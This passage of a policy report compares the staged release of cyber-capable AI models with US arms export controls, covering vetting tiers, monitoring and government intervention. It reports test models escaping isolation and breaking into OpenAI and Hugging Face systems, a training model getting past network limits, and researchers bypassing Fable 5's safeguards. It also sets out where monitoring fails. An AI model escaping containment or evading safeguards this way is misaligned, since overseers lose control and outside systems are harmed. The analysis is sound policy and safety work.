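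Within those limits, officials took a small step, waited, and took another if Russia did nothing beyond protest. Russia answered with verbal warnings and veiled nuclear threats. It moved some tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus but kept control of them, and it did not attack a NATO member. By early 2023 Ukraine had received or been promised much of what the United States had ruled out a year earlier. The limits also loosened. Kyiv agreed not to hit Russia with Western weapons, and American officials signaled that they would not object if Ukraine used its own.

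Gans used the same phrase for learning about a technology's harms, but Stein uses it for learning how an adversary will react. The capabilities of a Patriot battery were well known, but nobody knew how Putin would respond to it. Stein thinks Putin may not have known either, because leaders sometimes discover their preferences only when they have to choose. That makes studying the rival in advance less useful and gives the supplier a reason to test the rival's reaction in small steps.

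Besides watching Russia's behaviour, the United States gathered information through intelligence and direct talks. In autumn 2022, after Ukrainian troops had broken through near Kharkiv and pushed towards Kherson, US intelligence overheard Russian commanders discussing when and how they might use a tactical nuclear weapon. The most senior American and Russian generals then discussed the conditions under which Russia would use one, which were consistent with its published doctrine. The director of the CIA separately warned his Russian counterpart of the consequences. A supplier staging a release without such a channel to its rival would have to learn everything from the rival's behaviour.

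Stein cautions that without direct evidence of Russia's intentions, nobody can be sure that American restraint prevented escalation. Past success is also a poor guide, because a threshold can move when the battlefield changes. Stein quotes Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, who warned that a government advancing in small steps will probably not know when it has crossed a red line. Stein worried in particular that Russia might face defeat, which tends to make leaders accept greater risks, or that the poor performance of its conventional forces might lead it to rely more on nuclear weapons.

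### Did the slow pace help Russia?

Some critics think the caution was mistaken from the start. They argue that Putin never meant to use a nuclear weapon, because he would have lost the support of China and India, and that the West was deterring itself. Stein replies that analysts made similar arguments in early 2022 about why a rational Putin would not invade. Other critics accept the early caution but say it lasted too long. They argue that once Russia had let the supply convoys through, the pauses only limited Ukraine's ability to fight back while Russia attacked its power stations and cities.

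Pauses also give the enemy time to adapt. After HIMARS destroyed Russian ammunition depots in the summer of 2022, Russia moved its depots farther back and learned to jam the rockets' satellite guidance. That winter it dug deep defensive lines in the south while Western governments debated whether to send tanks. In 2024 it moved many of its bombers beyond the range of ATACMS before Ukraine had permission to fire them at Russian airfields. The Liberal Patriot's *Against Escalation Management* goes further and argues that fine-tuning aid this way increases the risk of conflict it is supposed to reduce.

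Stein replies that deliveries would probably have been slow under any policy, because Ukraine used missiles and shells faster than Western factories could make them and its soldiers needed training on advanced equipment. Russia would also have moved its depots after the first strikes however many launchers arrived at once, and the longer supply lines hampered it somewhat. But Stein concedes that shortages don't explain the refusal to send long-range missiles, which came directly from the policy of restraint. Stein defends that refusal by arguing that Russia may have left the convoys alone partly because the United States had kept its promise to stay out of the fighting. If so, the lack of attacks doesn't show that restraint was unnecessary.

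The critics' case is strongest on long-range missiles, where neither shortages nor training explains the delay. After the permission of November 2024, Russia published a looser nuclear doctrine and fired a new intermediate-range missile at the city of Dnipro, a strike Putin presented as a response, but it attacked no NATO member. Supporters of caution can cite the missile strike and critics can cite the limits of the reaction, so the argument remains unsettled. It is clearer that Western governments gained information from each pause while Ukraine suffered the harm of waiting. Defenders outside an AI developer's first group of users are in a position similar to Ukraine's.

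### Overdue inventories

The war in Ukraine also tested end-use monitoring. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024) covers items under the stricter level of Golden Sentry, such as Javelins, Stingers and night-vision devices. By 2 June 2023 Ukraine had received about $1.699 billion worth of them. Inventories were overdue for more than $1.005 billion worth, or 59 per cent of the total value.

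The Pentagon's database flags an item as overdue if nobody has counted it within 90 days of its entry, or within a year of the last count, so an overdue missile is not necessarily missing. It might be sitting in a depot, or Ukrainian troops might have fired it without reporting the serial number. The inspectors did not examine whether anyone had diverted weapons. AFP's *Pentagon inspector points to shortfall in Ukraine weapons tracking* (2024) reported that the Pentagon said it had no evidence of illicit diversion, but that is weak reassurance when so many counts are overdue.

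The causes were mostly mundane. American staff left Kyiv before the invasion and could travel little after they returned. In March 2023, one US government employee from the responsible office and three local staff covered the supply hubs in a neighbouring country. Ukrainian forces had ten barcode scanners, none of them at the front. The Pentagon had no procedure for monitoring in a war zone until December 2022, and the Air Force office in charge of one type of missile did not know it had to report serial numbers.

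The new procedure let Ukraine count the weapons itself when Americans could not. In a sample of 174 items that entered the database between October 2022 and February 2023, Ukrainian personnel had counted 42 per cent, Americans had counted 36 per cent, and nobody had counted the rest. The share of all monitored items that were overdue for a count fell from 87 per cent in February 2023 to 56 per cent in July. But Ukraine, which the system was supposed to check, did much of the counting itself.

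Weapons from third countries were even harder to track. The United States allowed 14 partner nations to transfer monitored weapons to Ukraine, but the State Department did not always tell the officials who kept the database. Some of these weapons may therefore have still been listed under the country that donated them.

### A missile, a hosted model and a set of weights

Missiles were hard to monitor in Ukraine even though each had a serial number and could be in only one place at a time. The table compares a missile with the two ways a developer can hand over an AI model.

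| | Missile | Hosted model | Set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | By serial number, if inspectors can reach it | The provider can log every request | Unreliable, because a recipient can make copies unseen |
| Wear | Firing destroys it, and it ages in storage | The provider maintains or retires it | None, though newer models may overtake it |
| Dependence on the supplier | For spares, replacements and often targeting data | For every use | Little, once the recipient has computers and staff to run it |
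| Recall | Needs the recipient's cooperation | Immediate for future use, impossible for results already obtained | Practically impossible to verify |
| Cost of a further copy | Close to that of the first | No copy leaves the provider, which pays for computing | Almost nothing |

Hosted access gives a supplier more control than it has over an exported weapon. When the United States wanted to put pressure on Ukraine in March 2025, it could not take back the missiles it had delivered, but it suspended intelligence-sharing for about a week. A hosted model is more like the intelligence than the missiles, because the recipient needs a continuing service.

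However, the provider's logs record only what a user asked and what the model answered, not whether a bank repaired the flaw the model found or a ministry used it to break into someone else's network. A user can also pass on an answer or let an outsider work through its account, which is the software equivalent of an unauthorised resale. End-use monitoring of a hosted model would therefore need evidence from outside the logs, such as published repairs or inspections the user has agreed to.

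Weights have more in common with the bomb designs that the United States shared with Britain in 1958, because both give the recipient knowledge that it can keep and copy. But a bomb design is of little use without plutonium or enriched uranium and the factories to handle them, while anyone with enough computing power can run weights. Selling a weaker version is also less reliable if only removable safeguards make it weaker, so a smaller model that never had the dangerous ability is a safer export than a capable one trained to refuse.

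The review before transfer is the American control that applies most fully to model weights. Conditions on use and resale can still bind a recipient that fears exposure or values the relationship, as Britain did, but the supplier can no longer rely on serial numbers, worn parts or the need for spares to enforce them.

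## How does a developer run a staged release?

A developer that stages access to a hosted model does most of the work that several government offices share in an American arms sale. It tests the model with the safeguards off, chooses the first users, and verifies who they are. It then limits what they may use the model for, reviews their use, and decides at each gate whether to widen or withdraw access.

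Anthropic and OpenAI both took these steps in 2026. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the main example. OpenAI made some different choices about which users and abilities to restrict.

### Testing with the safeguards off

A developer needs to know what a model can do without safeguards, because users will have those capabilities if the safeguards fail. The capabilities also determine how strict the release has to be. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" level, the company needs such safeguards even during development, whether or not it plans a release.

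OpenAI first rated a model High for cybersecurity in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, in August because tests had shown critical hacking abilities.

A developer can also choose how much of its testing to publish. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic released a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, its first such document for a model it wasn't selling. Such an account lets outsiders question the reasons for a restriction even if they can't use the model.

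If the tests miss an ability, the developer may learn of it only when a user finds it. The tests themselves can also cause harm, even before the model has any outside users. In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal cybersecurity tests on models with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

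OpenAI's later procedure reflects this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, divides the work into research, internal deployment and external deployment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post, describes the first two stages:

- During research, frontier models train without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. OpenAI can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order, and this control does not depend on each research project building its own off switch.
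- During internal deployment, employees may connect the model to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. Isolation then gives less protection, so OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring.

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training got past network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company's own staff are in effect the first group of users, and problems during their use are evidence about whether to give outsiders access.

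### Choosing the first users

Differential access, a framework from June 2025, gives developers a way to match users to capabilities. It is meant to give defenders an advantage over attackers, so even its strictest option gives some defenders access. A complete ban would leave defenders unable to counter attackers who find a substitute for the model.

| Approach | Capability it suits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
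|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Low risk, or no greater than that of existing open-weight models | Everyone, with early access or funding for some important defenders | Attackers benefit as well |
| Manage Access | Medium to high risk | Defenders who pass identity checks, with controls on what each may do | Complicated to run, and slows adoption |
| Deny by Default | Highest risk, such as attack abilities comparable to a state's | A select few, under strict vetting and constant monitoring | Most defenders go without |

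The developer first assesses what the model can do for attack and defence, then sets a goal, such as repairing widely used open-source software. Next it assesses how well each possible user could use and protect the capability, and how many others depend on that user. A large software supplier may rate highly on both, while a local hospital may matter greatly to its patients but have almost no security staff.

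The three approaches are points on a scale, and a developer can apply different ones to different users of the same model. It might give a software supplier controlled access to a risky model while refusing small businesses. It could still help the hospital by giving it a weaker tool built from the model, or by having an expert team run the model on the hospital's behalf. The right approach also changes over time, because once anyone can download an equally capable model, restricting the original mostly inconveniences defenders.

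If a developer chooses users poorly, access goes unused or the programme leaves some important software unchecked. These failures are easier to overlook than misuse because they don't trigger alerts.

### Project Glasswing, April to October 2026

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with twelve named partners, including itself, and over 40 other organisations. In the framework's terms, this was somewhere between Manage Access and Deny by Default. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release models of similar ability widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards first on a less capable model, where a failure would do less damage.

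Money also affects who can take part. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers could hardly pay such prices.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that most of the new members provided critical infrastructure, and many maintained code that other organisations relied on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The group covered sectors that had little representation in the first round, such as power, water and healthcare, and each member had to meet security requirements before getting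 access.

The new users included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). OpenAI also gave allied institutions access. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, ENISA, national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry among the company's users.

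Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most about a thousandth of that number, so adding members by hand could not have met the need in time.

Later in June, Anthropic began offering one model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that blocked cyber requests useful for both attack and defence, and gave vetted users Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions. On 2 June Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. Offering two versions widened access to the model's other abilities without waiting for a solution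 to that problem. Fable's safeguards seem to have avoided much of the need for precision by blocking legitimate security work along with attacks.

Other users can still get nearly the same performance. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are also one model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards were triggered.

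In August Anthropic also staged the release by type of access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is riskiest because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic therefore put Mythos 5 inside its code-scanning product. Business customers could scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but they could not use the scanner to ask Mythos other questions. A person had to approve each patch.

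On 6 October, Anthropic opened Glasswing's successor, an expanded version of its Cyber Verification Program. The program had given security professionals fewer refusals on weaker models, and the expansion added the Mythos models. Glasswing's members moved to the highest of three tiers. They kept their access on the old terms and did not need new approval for current models.

### Verifying who they are

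Glasswing began with organisations that Anthropic had selected, whereas the new programme takes applications. That requires published rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out these tiers in early December 2026:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Simulated attacks with the owner's permission, building exploits | Simulated attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
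| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a paid account and government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that its users log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works.

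Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants must show that they do security testing. A security-testing firm can cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either can provide a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. In-house and government teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

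For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant in depth together with the US government. The applicant has to show that it is authorized to test such systems and explain what it can't do under Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators.

Meeting these requirements does not guarantee approval. Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company also considers the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the capability, and whether anyone could compel the applicant to give access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The criteria name no country, but a firm whose government can order it to hand over technology would have trouble meeting them, so they could exclude most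 firms in a rival state. They might also exclude some of an ally's defence contractors.

In April, Anthropic limited the first Mythos model to about 50 organisations. By December, an individual researcher could apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work and hope for an answer in two days. OpenAI was stricter with individuals. Its programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for advanced work. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's strongest models. They also need a physical security key to log in. OpenAI says organisations in Red need separate approval to use the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber.

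Vetting can fail by admitting people who shouldn't have access or by rejecting or delaying real defenders. A developer may spot an impostor only when an account does something that doesn't fit the work its owner described. Anthropic said in December that high demand was pushing Red Team reviews past the two-week target. Much of the vetting also relies on applicants' own statements. Anthropic's published rules require only an attestation for most security controls, whereas American officials inspect a storage site before delivering the most sensitive weapons.

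### Limiting what they may do

Even a genuine security team can misuse a model, so both developers also restrict what their models may be used for. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. By default, approval covers only work on an organisation's own code and systems, plus independent research under the rules of a bug bounty programme.

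A security firm needs separate approval to use Claude for customers, and the approval depends on how much access those customers have to the model. The firm can apply to have its own staff use Claude and deliver a finished report. It can also apply to sell a defensive product built on the model if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. In December, Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

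OpenAI bars Daybreak users from reselling access or building it into products for outsiders. It has a separate partner programme for firms that want to serve customers. Its partners include Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

Contracts set these limits, but the model and its filters have to enforce many of them. Filters around a model can block a request, and the model's training can make it refuse a request that the filters let through. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the two tiers relaxed these controls when OpenAI introduced them in August. Blue offered the company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters around it. Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less and to perform better on some specialised tasks.

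OpenAI then measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting around a login.

| Version | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters barely changed the results, because the model's training still led it to refuse. OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and it measures how often a model responds rather than whether its attacks work. On another OpenAI test, which asked models to find flaws and write useful reports, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol, probably because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. A defender who mainly wants to find and repair flaws may therefore lose little by staying in the Blue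 tier.

Limits that are too tight block legitimate work. Axios reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models, and Anthropic warns that even approved users may find some permitted work blocked. Limits that are too loose are harder to notice because users get what they asked for and have no reason to complain, so the developer has to find those cases in its own records.

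### What monitoring can and cannot see

A provider that hosts its model can log requests and answers, and may also be able to log the steps the model takes if it works through the provider's own tools. Software can scan these records for signs of harm, and people can review the cases it flags. When OpenAI's systems find activity that seems unsafe, the company may block the answer, send the request to a less capable model or begin enforcement against the account, according to SC Media. Its reviewers consider how severe the activity is and whether the user has done it before.

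But the records often don't show whether a request is legitimate. Suppose a tester asks a model to break into a bank's payment server. The provider can read the request and may see whether the attempt succeeds, but it can't tell from those records whether the bank gave permission or whether the tester really works there. This is why it matters that Anthropic requires red teams to get approval in advance. And if someone divides a project among several providers, each provider sees only part of it.

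A customer's privacy terms can reduce the evidence further. Many businesses want zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. This is especially reasonable for security work, where the records may describe unrepaired flaws. A foreign ministry may be reluctant to leave such records with an American company, because a court could order their release or someone could steal them.

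During 2026, Anthropic changed its rules on whether customers with zero data retention could join its verification programme. They were not eligible under the first application form, *Cyber Use Case*. By July, according to Anthropic, they could join by setting up a separate workspace in which it kept their data. By October, organisations with a retention exemption for Anthropic's most capable models could use the programme without retention. Otherwise, Anthropic requires data from the Mythos models to be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring.

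Anthropic's longer-term solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would run automated checks on records stored in the customer's own infrastructure. It was not yet generally available in early December. If it works, Anthropic could look for misuse without holding the records itself, though human reviewers might find it harder to investigate unclear cases. OpenAI's approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, and a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention has to set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

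Many organisations buy access to a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of directly from its developer, so the reseller's system determines which records the developer can review. On Google's Agent Platform, a customer in Anthropic's programme has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for every model and location it uses. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, did not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore limited the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already had a retention exemption, which leaves it little to review for those customers.

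When people use Claude through a coding tool or other product, another company sits between them and Anthropic. Anthropic allows the two lower tiers on such products but not Specialized Access. When a security firm delivers only finished reports, Anthropic can monitor the firm's use of the model but may know little about the customers who receive them. Approving each service separately is a sensible precaution, because the developer then at least knows what the intermediary intends to sell and who operates the model.

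Monitoring can fail unnoticed, since a lack of alerts may mean that users are behaving well or that nobody can see what they are doing. A developer can check by having testers imitate misuse from known accounts and counting how much the system catches. Monitoring also takes substantial computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's tighter controls during development at 20 per cent.

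### Setting the evidence for the next gate

A developer could open the next stage on a fixed date, when rivals catch up, or when its safeguards pass a test. A fixed date is easy for users to plan around but doesn't account for what the current stage has revealed. Waiting for rivals limits the added risk, but by then the head start is over. Testing the safeguards addresses the danger most directly, provided the developer decides in advance what counts as passing.

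Anthropic made general release depend on better safeguards, but it also had a reason to hurry because it estimated that others would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It expanded Glasswing in June after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Neither the April nor the June announcement specifies a result that would have kept Anthropic at the current stage. In April the company did promise to report within 90 days on what it had learned and on the repairs it could disclose, which gives outsiders something to judge afterwards.

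A stricter gate might cap how often outside testers can get past the safeguards and how often the safeguards block approved work. It could also require patches for most of the serious flaws from the previous stage before more people can search for them. Without such figures, a developer under commercial pressure can call almost any result good enough.

OpenAI has a clearer internal process. Under its Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI has also begun to require a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by stronger evidence throughout training, that the model behaves as intended. The company accepts that this will slow releases. But OpenAI itself still collects and judges the evidence,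 and it earns money from the release.

Outside assessors could help with this conflict of interest. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo looks for models that might secretly work against their developers, and METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Transluce studies gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training.

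Critics think the arrangement is too narrow. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the assessments. Another gap, for staged release, is that none of the announced work directly checks whether OpenAI vets its cyber users well. The announced work covers how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them.

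### Widening access or withdrawing it

When the evidence supports a wider release, a developer can widen access in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra after the delay in August. According to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI began offering the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, with paying ChatGPT users and cloud customers to follow over the coming days. By November Astra was part of OpenAI's standard service, with standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue users got the same restricted version, and only Red users could have Astra with fewer refusals.

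OpenAI widened access to the model but limited its most sensitive abilities to a small group, much as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. OpenAI treated some later models the same way, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, although Blue users already had fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol. It was working on giving Blue users the less restricted Astra too. A defender in the Blue tier therefore has to choose between the newest model and one that refuses less.

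Lower prices also widen access. Mythos 5.2 started at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 per cent less than Glasswing members would have paid for Mythos Preview after their credits ran out. The lower price matters most to organisations that qualify for access but have little money for security.

A developer can reduce access by lowering a user's tier, restoring the safeguards, suspending the account or no longer offering the model. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console has more Red Team or Specialized users than its tier allows, all its workspaces automatically lose the programme's access until it is back within the limit. OpenAI required existing individual members of Daybreak to meet new account-security rules, including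 a physical key, by 1 October 2026 or lose access.

A developer has these powers only while it keeps the weights, and even then withdrawing access can harm users. A hospital or ministry that has built its defences around a model may lose them in the middle of an attack, and may not know whether the cause was a breach of the rules, a commercial decision or a government order. Under a fair procedure, the developer would warn the user first where delay is safe, explain the reason and allow an appeal. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants reapply after seven days, but its published rules describe no comparable process for a member whose access it has withdrawn.

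Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want an independent body, not developers, to design the tiers. This body, which could be a national AI safety institute, would publish the criteria and the evidence each tier requires. Developers can assign models to tiers quickly, but nobody independent verifies the result. Legal thresholds carry more authority but are slow and coarse. An independent body would address developers' conflict of interest, but a national institute also answers to a government, which may have its own views about which foreign users should get access first.

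## How do governments decide who gets access?

In January 2025 the US government announced a rule that sorted countries into groups, then dropped it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review of new models, and ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American companies, so these decisions also affected what people in other countries could use.

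### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before President Biden left office. The rule covered advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. The bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes how the rule treated different countries.

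| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Listed allies and partners | No licence needed | No licence needed if the exporter was based in the United States or a listed ally |
| Most other countries | Licence normally granted up to a national quota, then refused; small orders exempt | Same exception for American and allied exporters; others needed a licence |
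| Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | Licence normally refused | No exception |

Approved American and allied companies could also build data centres in the middle group of countries. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country.

The control on weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. The list of controlled models would therefore have shrunk as open-weight models improved. The rule did not restrict hosted access, so a bank in the middle group could still have sent requests to a model on American servers.

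On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Chipmakers had warned that it could push some countries towards Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't count on American AI, according to PBS's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The rule never took full effect, so nobody could observe whether those countries would have gone elsewhere.

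The Commerce Department promised a replacement and told its staff not to enforce the old rule in the meantime. Dropping the rule also eliminated its planned export category for model weights, so when the department wanted to restrict a particular model a year later, it had to rely on other powers.

### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gives the text. It told agencies to design a voluntary procedure within 60 days, with these steps:

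1. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.
2. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government work together to select those partners, who get early access partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

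The 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model, and those partners may get it well before the public does. The order does not set how much earlier they can get it.

Earlier drafts of the executive order were stricter. One reportedly made the review mandatory and another allowed 90 days for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter period because developers could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a release. He also wrote that the review should apply only to models with a meaningful jump in cyber capabilities, not to every new version, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026).

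A review that doesn't delay a release places little burden on developers, but it also gives the government little time to act on what it finds. The order doesn't specify any finding that would hold a model back, and the relevant section doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or approval. The review does give officials a chance to prepare, and a separate provision sets up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they search for flaws and distribute patches.

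The order also leaves "trusted partners" undefined and doesn't mention allies. Its examples of infrastructure operators that might get help are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order doesn't prohibit a developer and the government from choosing a British bank, but the bank would have no right under it to be considered.

The agencies met their 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported that the procedure was final, but the White House did not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The procedure was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

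The government has good reason to keep the test secret, since developers could train models to do well on it and attackers could learn from it what to look for. The criteria for choosing partners are less sensitive. The Pentagon publishes much of its procedure for arms sales, and Anthropic publishes the requirements for its own access tiers. But a foreign hospital that wants early access to a covered model can't tell from the order what it would have to show or to whom.

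### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order was issued, the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

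At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or making it available to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

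Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Even vetted access would not have solved this problem, because a developer may know that a customer is an American power company without knowing the citizenship of each engineer who logs in.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company was complying but that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company argued against recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds, because applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

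The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored access to the model for a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

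Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model the company tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If that is right, keeping Fable 5 from foreign users did not keep this particular ability from China. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only what was in Amazon's report, so it can't show how much further a skilled attacker might have taken the same technique.

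Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it blocked ordinary users' harmless coding requests more often too.

Lutnick attached conditions when he lifted the controls. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on procedures for future models. Lutnick said Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. Separately, Anthropic promised the government early access to test models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Early testing remained voluntary under the June order, but Anthropic now had a strong reason to agree to it.

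### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters suit emergencies because the bureau can act before it has written a rule for the whole industry. But other companies may not know what triggered the letter or whether they could receive one.

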